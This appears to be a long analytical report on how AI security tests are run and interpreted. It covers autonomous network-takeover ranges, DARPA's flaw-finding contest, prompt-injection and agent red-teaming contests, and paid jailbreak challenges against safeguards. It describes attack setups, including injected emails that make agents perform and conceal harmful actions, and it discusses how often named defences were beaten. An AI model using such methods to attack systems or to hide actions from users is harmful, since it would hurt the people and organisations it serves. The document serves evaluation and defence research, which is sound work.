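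Long chains also magnify small differences in reliability. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and one failure ends the run, it will complete all 32 steps in about 19% of runs and average 15 steps. At 98% per step, it will complete all 32 in about 52% of runs and average 23. This is a simplification, since real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them, but it shows how a modest, steady improvement could produce an apparently sudden jump from no takeovers to several. Partial credit would have revealed that improvement earlier.

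Partial credit is also the only way to compare models that never finish. AISI used it in summer 2026 to estimate how far models with downloadable weights were behind the leading companies' models. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model it tested, didn't finish The Last Ones but got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.

A model's rank by steps completed depends on where in the attack chain testers compare the models. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A range that ended at step 7 would have put GLM-5.2 in first place. AISI adds that testers can't tell from the step count whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters because an attacker with some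 experience could supply the plan.

Some researchers score each stage of an attack separately. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, reviewed 81 papers on AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. One benchmark they describe, PentestEval, divides the work into 346 tasks, each from one stage of an attack, and the models did worst at deciding what to do next. The survey found that most benchmarks still use all-or-nothing scores, which make it hard to tell whether an agent has become more capable or merely adapted to the test.

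### A range with no planted route

AISI published the results for its hardest range on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route left open on purpose. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed and had experts review the design's security. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, carried out a review.

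GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault unrelated to the model cut short its twelfth. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate above about 78% in this set-up, with 95% confidence. This is a much firmer result than the three successes out of ten on The Last Ones.

With no planted route, the models had to find weaknesses that the designers and reviewers had missed. This answers one of the main objections to puzzles and earlier ranges, that the player is looking for something the organisers hid. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

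The fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and those figures made the headlines. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even the slower model costs much less than a company would pay a team of professional testers. Some reports also compare the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

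Thesis9 reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively attackers who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that these models can move through a well-built network from the inside, but not that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

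AISI also tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies for the public, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Comparing these failures with GPT-6 Astra's complete success can make the difference between the models look larger than it is, because a single range with an all-or-nothing score doesn't show how far each model is from the threshold. A broader test gives a better idea of the difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluated the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, about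 two and a half times as many as the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

### What changes when someone is defending

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding, so the result leaves open whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access after a defender noticed them. This matters more the more steps an attack takes. If each of 32 steps had an independent 3% chance of alerting a defender, someone would notice the attacker in 62% of runs.

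*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents defended networks while other AI agents attacked them. The networks ranged from 2 to 30 machines and included commercial training labs and two military-grade ranges. Without defenders, attackers succeeded at rates of 41% to 100%, depending on the range. With defenders, the rates fell to between 0% and 55%. On one set of networks, the best defensive strategies protected every flag, sometimes for as little as $1.31 a session.

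On the two military-grade ranges, the outcome depended heavily on the network. In a scenario based on military intelligence, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines for the 48 minutes of the exercise. In a company scenario, the attacker still got in, but took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. Slowing an attack could help a great deal if a company's staff can step in after a few hours, but much less if nobody checks the alerts until after the weekend.

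The paper concludes that the critical factor in how well defenders did was monitoring, meaning the systems that record network activity. Every attacker that moved from one machine to another used login details, which can make an intruder look like an employee. The AI defenders also made the same kinds of security mistakes as human teams.

Alias Robotics, which makes the CAI agent, has a commercial interest in these results. It features the experiments in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, which argues that static tests have become too predictable. But the direction of the effect fits the CyberArena matches, in which models captured far fewer flags once an opponent was making repairs. Results from two quite different set-ups thus both indicate that a test without a defender overstates what an attacker would achieve against a good defender.

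The size of the effect is much less certain. A defender in an exercise knows that an attack is under way, has only one network to watch and is on duty throughout. If the range has no employees, the defender can also cut off machines and cancel passwords without interrupting anyone's work. Real security teams have to weigh these measures against the disruption they cause, and they also deal with many false alarms. Exercises can restrict the attacker too, since an intruder in a real network can wait for weeks, which is impossible in a 48-minute exercise. The experiments also took place months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show that an AI defender would have stopped it.

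Automated barriers have a poor record of keeping tests difficult. He and colleagues list a 2025 benchmark on which every agent scored zero whenever a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, protected the target. Within about a year, the Astra models were getting past the automated controls on Zero Energy. Tests with a defender who adapts should stay difficult for longer, but Sperisen and colleagues note that they cost considerably more to build and that their results depend on the defender's skill. A model's failure against an excellent team is little evidence that a small business with no security team would be safe from it. AISI's older ranges, though unrealistic in other ways, may be quite a fair model of such a business.

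### Planted and real flaws in DARPA's contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran over two years, also came closer to real work. Teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that banks, hospitals and utilities depend on. The seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of this code, into which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

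DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and produced 11 patches for real flaws. The maintainers of one program had found and patched one of the 18 in parallel.

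DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, and when it corrected the number to 63, the share found rose from 77% to 86%, although the systems had found no more flaws. These percentages pool the work of seven teams, so they overstate what a company could expect from any one system.

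The organisers know where they planted all 63 flaws, so they can count how many the systems missed. The teams collectively missed nine. Nobody can do the same count for real flaws, because nobody knows how many remain in the 54 million lines of code. The 18 real flaws that the systems found could be most of them or only a small fraction.

An answer key can't show whether the planted flaws resemble the ones that matter. Organisers have to choose flaws that they can insert and check, while a real flaw in widely used software has survived examination by its developers and perhaps by attackers. The 18 real discoveries are therefore valuable, because they prove that the systems could find flaws the organisers hadn't planted. Every team found at least one real flaw. These discoveries don't establish that the systems find 86% of real flaws, and DARPA doesn't say how serious the 18 were.

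The systems cost about $152 per competition task to run. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer to people who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But companies pay bounties only for flaws that people find, while the $152 was spent whether or not the system found anything. The cost per real flaw would be a better comparison, but DARPA doesn't give it. The $152 presumably also excludes the cost of the two years that teams spent developing their systems.

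The contest's most useful feature for judging risk is that it scored repairs as well as discoveries. A system that only finds flaws could help an attacker as much as a defender. DARPA rewarded teams for patching quickly, and they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. If attackers had the same tools, the outcome would depend on the flaws that the systems found but couldn't repair, which were 11 of the 54 planted ones. More recent tests also combine finding and repairing flaws. One example, listed by He and colleagues, is CyberGym-E2E, a 2026 benchmark of 920 tasks in which an agent has to discover a flaw, prove that it is real and patch it.

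A patch protects users only after the software's maintainers accept it and users install it, and users often hesitate because an update can break a system they rely on. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to increase as a result. Martin adds that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026, but attacks had not yet risen comparably.

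## Public contests to break the rules of AI models and agents

AI systems are the targets in contests to break a model's rules, whereas in hacking contests they attack or repair ordinary software. Two large rule-breaking contests took place on the Arena, an online platform run by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI developers' models and sells tools to protect them. Microsoft and several partners organised another, LLMail-Inject, in which entrants had to get past named defences.

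### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

This contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Entrants attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. The organisers released the scenarios in four weekly waves. An attack succeeded if the agent leaked confidential information, adopted a goal that its instructions ruled out, produced prohibited content or took a forbidden action. In one scenario, the entrant had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Entrants could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read.

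The organisers hid the models' identities by naming them after stars. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, entrants risked disqualification if they tried to identify a model, and had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest.

An AI judge ruled on each submission, and entrants could appeal to human experts at AISI. Entrants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly counted an attack as a success, so the count of successes may be somewhat high. The organisers later filtered the attacks with a stricter judge before building a test set from them.

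Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) reports success rates from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The best entrants did far better than those rates suggest. Five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each. If a unique break means beating one model in one scenario, the maximum was 968, and each of the five reached about 95% of it.

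### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of a contest that allowed only indirect prompt injection. The three-week contest offered $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping software, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen.

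Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had made an ordinary request. The entrant controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read, such as an email or a comment in a file. The entrant could see the whole conversation and the tools the agent had used, and knew exactly which harmful action to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn to act and reply.

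An attack usually succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attack has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an AI judge scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Most scenarios used both checks. The organisers based the pass mark on experience from earlier contests and didn't tune it on this contest's data.

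Each entrant saw the models under different random names, so the model selected by default was effectively random too. This spread the attackers fairly evenly, with 130 to 160 people trying most models. All 13 models failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

### What the success rate counts

In both contests, the success rate was the number of successes divided by the number of chats, where a chat is one try against one model. Entrants in the Arena contest could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 chats. The overall success rate was 3.2% of all chats, including exploratory tries, or 12.8% of the chats that entrants chose to submit.

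Reports of the 2025 contest also give very different success rates. Gray Swan's totals come to one success in 29 chats, or 3.5%. Zou, one of the organisers, gives one in 25 in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the contest, gives an average of 12.7%, made up of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. That average is almost twice the rate for the weakest model in Gray Swan's summary, so the paper must have counted or averaged differently. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time, which a reader would naturally take to mean one attempt in eight.

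The definition of success matters as much as the definition of an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, but roughly three-quarters of those did not count as successes because its reply failed other criteria, such as concealing the action. An agent that deletes someone's files harms them even if it tells them.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
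| Attempts that caused the harmful action | about 2% | about 16% |
| Attempts that also met the other criteria (the published rate) | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Attacks from the whole contest that worked when organisers reran them | 2.5% | 45% |

Opus 4.5 does better on every measure, but its advantage ranges from about threefold to eighteenfold. None of these figures is the chance that a given user will be hacked, which also depends on how often real attackers target such a user, how skilled they are, and what other protections are in place.

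### Thirteen broken scenarios instead of thirty

The results for Opus 4.5 also show why a success rate isn't a fixed chance that applies to every attempt. Its rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts comes to about 60 successes across 37 scenarios, since the organisers left the four pilot scenarios out of the final figures.

If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working and entrants divided their attempts evenly among the 37 scenarios, each scenario would receive about 324 attempts. The chance that all 324 fail is 0.995^324, or about 20%. At least one attempt should then have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of the 37, but this happened in 13.

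The successes were clustered, averaging four or five per broken scenario, with none in the other 24. Some scenarios were probably harder than others, and entrants may have concentrated on the ones that looked promising. An entrant who found a working attack could also change a few words and score again, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of attempts on each scenario and a way to recognise variants of the same attack.

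Because the successful attacks were clustered in 13 scenarios, the average success rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular use of the model. If entrants divided their attempts evenly among the scenarios, about 1.4% of attempts succeeded in those 13 and none succeeded in the rest. A company whose agent works in conditions like those of the 13 broken scenarios would face a higher risk than average, while another company might face a much lower one.

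Dziemian (2026) says in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on Gray Swan's website, that models kept breaking at a roughly constant rate and that more effort always produced more breaks. This is true of the total number of successful attacks, but that total includes variants of earlier ones. In their paper on the contest, Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the total for several models rose faster once entrants had found effective strategies and reused them. A count of newly broken scenarios would be better evidence that attackers kept finding new weaknesses.

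At least some of the 8,648 successful attacks were similar to one another, so the total overstates the number of separate weaknesses. The organisers found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They also found four smaller groups, and in four of the five groups every attack came from one person. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

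### Transfer between models

After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on the strongest models usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks taken from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

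The 2025 contest had the same asymmetry, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A company that runs two models from one developer as a precaution may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This is plausible, but the choice of scenarios may explain part of why these attacks transfer so well to other models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 can come only from scenarios in which someone beat it, and those scenarios were probably easier for attackers on any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would remove that problem. The organisers also say that the transfer results may have been inflated because entrants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

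An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to practise on the strongest one available. For developers, the results mean that attacks on weak models are a poor test of a strong one. Most of the 2,679 attacks were against weak models, including 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a low success rate across the whole set is little evidence of how well a strong model would resist attacks designed for it.

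### Attacks that fail the second time

Many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. At least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful action on the next.

The contest judged each attack on one trial per model. Suppose that entrants make 1,000 attempts with different attacks that each work 2% of the time, and ten with attacks that always work. The organisers would record about 30 successes, 20 of them lucky. If they reran those 30 attacks, only about ten would work again. The recorded success rate of 3% is a fair estimate of the average, but 30 is three times the number of reliable attacks. Single trials can also inflate the number of broken scenarios, because one lucky success is enough to count a scenario as broken. They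 can miss good attacks too, because an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing its only trial.

Some organisers have made successes easier to confirm by using targets that behave consistently. OpenAI, Google and the engineering association IEEE hosted a 2026 contest with a main prize pool of $240,000. According to *AI Agent Security Part 1 The Replay Benchmark and Trajectory Search EDA*, entrants had to return findings that the evaluator could replay and verify. The contest's agents ran in an offline environment that behaved the same way every time, but the agents that companies offer to customers are less consistent.

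Attackers can also try more than once. The organisers of the 2025 contest selected 4,700 of its best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. So a model that resists more than 95% of contest attempts may still fail quickly against someone who starts with a collection of good attacks.

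### Why the rates don't carry over to deployed products

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because entrants saw more than most real attackers would. Someone who sends a malicious email usually can't read the recipient's conversation with the agent and would have to find out separately which tools the agent has.

The organisers also asked AI companies to switch off the filters that some of them run around their models by default. A successful attack in the contest therefore shows that the model can be manipulated, but a filter might have stopped the same attack in a product.

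Other features of the contest made attacks harder. Entrants had only one turn, so they could not build on the agent's response. In most scenarios they also had to hide the result, which may not matter to a thief who needs one password. The average includes beginners, so it can't be an upper bound on what the best attackers would achieve. The contest gave attackers unusually good information, but nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

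The software around a model can greatly change how often attacks on it succeed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes tests of several models in the company's own agent harness against a single fixed attack. Adding a short instruction to ignore commands found in outside material cut the success rate against one model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. Attackers who adapted to the instruction would presumably have done better. Even so, a published rate applies to a model in a particular harness and may be very different in another company's harness.

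Realistic scenarios may also lower the rate at which attacks succeed. In the Arena contest, 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents succeeded, compared with 2.5% on coding agents. The organisers had based the coding scenarios on records of real coding sessions. They suggest that these sessions looked more like the models' safety training, and they plan to base more scenarios on real records.

### Does a small rate matter at scale?

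Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate leaves agents exposed, because they may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is the share of attacks that succeed, and most emails and web pages are not attacks. In an invented example, an agent reads 5,000 items a day, and one in 10,000 contains an attack. The agent would meet an attack every two days and, at 0.5%, one would succeed about every 400 days. A company with 1,000 such agents would have two or three successful attacks a day.

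This calculation still treats a real attack as an average contest attempt, but most contest attempts were part of a search for an attack that worked. A criminal who has found one can send it to thousands of people. When the organisers reran successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in the same scenario, at least half succeeded again. Against targets very similar to the one the attacker practised on, the success rate might therefore be nearer to 50% than to 0.5% until someone notices the attack and blocks it.

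Dziemian is right that 0.5% should not reassure anyone, although multiplying it by the number of inputs is the wrong way to estimate the danger. Harm is more likely to come in bursts, with the same attack hitting many victims after a long quiet period. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells protection against such attacks, but the contest data support the concern.

### Which findings hold up

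The firmest finding is that the weaknesses exist. Every model in both contests failed, and no doubt about the denominator can change that.

The broad ranking of models is also fairly sound. In the Arena contest, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 1,700 of 19,600 attempts and against Opus 4.5 in about 60 of 12,000, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the number of people who attacked a model had no clear connection with how often attacks on it succeeded. The US government's CAISI notes these sharp differences in its own account and says such comparisons can help people choose models for agents.

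Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design, and its models did best. Hiding the models' names partly protects against bias by entrants, but not against scenarios that happen to suit one developer's training.

Small differences between models are less reliable, because clustering leaves fewer independent successes than the total count. Two models at 1.0% and 1.3% could easily swap places in another contest. The 2025 contest's organisers also warn that adding OpenAI's o3 near the end, when entrants had already practised on other models, may have raised the rate of successful attacks against it.

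A model's ranking also depends on the type of attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the Arena contest by a wide margin, partly because it did very badly when operating a computer through its screen. When the organisers reran the selected attacks, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, found that leading models ranked differently against attacks made in one message than against attacks spread over several. The Arena contest allowed only one turn, so its ranking may not hold for longer exchanges.

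Neither contest showed that more capable models were reliably safer. In the Arena contest, attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored better on a difficult science test, but with only 13 models the link could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more than capability, though within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family the larger models resisted attacks better.

### Microsoft's contest against named defences

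The Gray Swan contests tested models largely on their own, whereas LLMail-Inject, which began in December 2024, tested defences built around a model. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that reads a user's email. Entrants could send the user one email and succeeded if it made the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. They knew which defence they faced but couldn't see the assistant's response, so they knew more about the defences than Gray Swan's entrants did, but less about what the assistant was doing.

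The main phase combined four email scenarios, several defences and two small models into 40 levels. Its 621 participants, in 292 teams, made 370,724 submissions, of which only 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded.

Abdelnabi and colleagues don't use that rate to compare levels, because it depends on how much work teams did on a level as well as how hard the level is. A team might need 500 tries to develop an attack on one level and then solve the next in one. The second level would look far easier even if the two were equally hard. They therefore also report the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it, and the number of tries that successful teams needed.

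| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it | Average tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | A trained filter looks for hidden instructions | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model won't obey it | 53% | not given |
| TaskTracker | Checks whether reading the email changed the model's internal state | 44% | 159 |
| LLM Judge | Asks a language model whether the email is an attack | 32% | 506 |
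| All together | An attack must get past every defence | 17% | not given |

The team figures are for GPT-4o-mini in the scenario where the attacker also had to steal a number from another email. They cover only teams that had tried all four scenarios, which were probably more persistent than most. The average numbers of tries cover the whole main phase, and a few very long efforts raise them considerably. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the defences were to beat.

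These results are a much better guide than the 0.8% figure to what a determined attacker could do. More than half of the teams beat Prompt Shield, and about one in six beat all the defences together. The defences still helped, detecting about 21,400 (88%) of the roughly 24,400 submissions that made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted. A real attacker whose email is caught may also lose the chance to try again, whereas the contest didn't penalise failed submissions.

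After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 recorded attacks that had made the assistant try to send a message. A combination of detectors caught 99.8% of them, although one team in six had beaten the combined defences in the live contest. Most of the recorded attacks were not designed to get past all the defences at once, and a detector's success against old attacks is weak evidence of how well it would do against people who are trying to beat it.

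The recorded attacks are useful for testing newer models. Attacks from the contest succeeded 22.8% of the time against GPT-5, even when it was set to reason at length. Attacks from existing benchmarks for agents had succeeded against it at most 0.2% of the time. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had a model write 500 new attacks based on what contestants had done. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody had refined them against either model, so a patient attacker would probably do better.

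### The Arena in 2026

Gray Swan has since made the indirect prompt injection contest a regular event. Reflection's report lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with scenarios that include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. Repeating the contest keeps the attacks up to date, but each round changes both the models and the scenarios, so a lower success rate in a later round does not by itself show that models have improved. Organisers would need to keep some old models and scenarios in each round to compare results over time.

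On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection funded the $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public Arena have their guardrails in place, while private contests for AI companies sometimes use models without them.

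Reflection says the October contest targets agents in the harnesses that companies use in their products. This should make its results more relevant to customers than those of the earlier contest. The results will also be harder to attribute, since an attack could fail because of the model, the harness or a filter.

Fredrikson also says that attacks now take more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to make them. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, entrants broke some open models within minutes and usually broke even the best-protected ones within about a day. If skilled entrants become scarce, success rates could fall without the models becoming any less vulnerable.

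Automated attackers can supply some of the missing effort. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection had Gray Swan test it with Shade, an AI attacker trained partly on techniques from the Arena. Shade made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Reflection reports that individual attempts rarely succeeded, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios involving cyber attacks, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection. Shade succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios involving biological and chemical weapons.

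## Paid challenges to defeat one safeguard, and what it means when nobody succeeds

Entrants broke every model in the Gray Swan contests. AI companies also offer prizes for defeating a single safeguard, and sometimes nobody wins. A company can then cite the failed attempts as evidence that the safeguard works. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people tried, what they could see and what the organisers counted as success.

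### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that run alongside Claude. One checks what the user types, and another checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would give untrained people detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 800 applications and 405 invitations. It counts 183 participants as active because they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

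The second test was open to the public for a week in February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that they shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another team's jailbreak to be borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and needed part of the answer to the last one.

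| | First test | Public week |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

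Anthropic also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question of the public week, so the figure probably leaves out those who tried that question and failed. The "over 3,000 hours" Anthropic usually cites for the first test is near the bottom of the range it gives.

The two tests probably had different targets. The first targeted a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built an updated version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't state which version it used in the week-long public test, but the topic matches the updated one, and Anthropic described the week as a test before deployment.

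The results are too limited to show that Anthropic weakened the safeguard to make it usable. Participants in the public week found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been exactly as easy to break as the public version, there would have been a 44% chance of no success in 3,000 hours, or 28% in 4,720 hours.

### What Anthropic counted as a failure

The zero in the first test also depends on scoring decisions. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers and didn't count it. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone, but an attacker wouldn't care which part failed, so the zero doesn't describe the whole system that participants were attacking.

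Participants also had partial successes. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions. When Anthropic required full detail, no report passed on more than five questions. The company says many high-scoring answers exploited the marking scheme and would have been of little practical use.

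Anthropic argues that partial success is much less dangerous when a project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6%. The argument assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another company's model.

### How much a run of failures rules out

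Suppose that attempts are independent and each has the same small chance *p* of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* failures, the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper limit, and they call the shortcut for calculating it the rule of three.

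The same calculation works for hours of effort. With no success in 3,000 hours, the upper limit is one break per 1,000 hours. Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours would lower it to about one per 1,600 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

A limit of one break per 1,000 hours isn't very comforting. At that rate, ten people working 100 hours each would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and the public put in more than 3,000 hours in a single week.

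Even this limit is valid only if the success rate is constant, everyone is equally skilled and each hour of effort is independent of the others. Anthropic's tests show why none of these assumptions is safe.

It matters when a test stops, because the success rate can change. Suppose that Anthropic had closed the public week after five days and that participants had spread their effort evenly, for a total of about 2,600 hours. Nobody had yet cleared all eight questions, so the upper limit would have been about one clearance per 880 hours. At that rate, the remaining 1,060 hours should have produced one or two clearances at most, on average, but there were four. People had presumably learned from their earlier failures, and Anthropic had announced the cash prizes only on the third day.

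Participants also vary in skill, so an average over everyone can hide how little time the best attackers spent. If three participants are experts and each spends 50 hours without finding a break, those 150 hours are still compatible with an expert finding one every 50 hours on average, no matter how many thousands of hours beginners add to the total. Anthropic's participants included both newcomers and full-time bug hunters. A later section discusses whether prizes attract the right people.

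The hours are also not independent, so a more cautious approach is to count each person as a single trial, as Kaur does with one expert's successive probes. With 183 people and no success, the upper limit on the success rate is 1.6%, which would allow as many as 160 successes if 10,000 such people tried. In the public week, four of the 339 counted participants (1.2%) cleared every question.

All of these failures make the 3/*n* limit too low for skilled, persistent attackers on a safeguard that doesn't change. But some features of the public week favoured the attackers. Anthropic points out that a criminal would have no grader to check answers and would have to test the instructions in practice. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

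### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited readers of the technology forum Hacker News to try to make it reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

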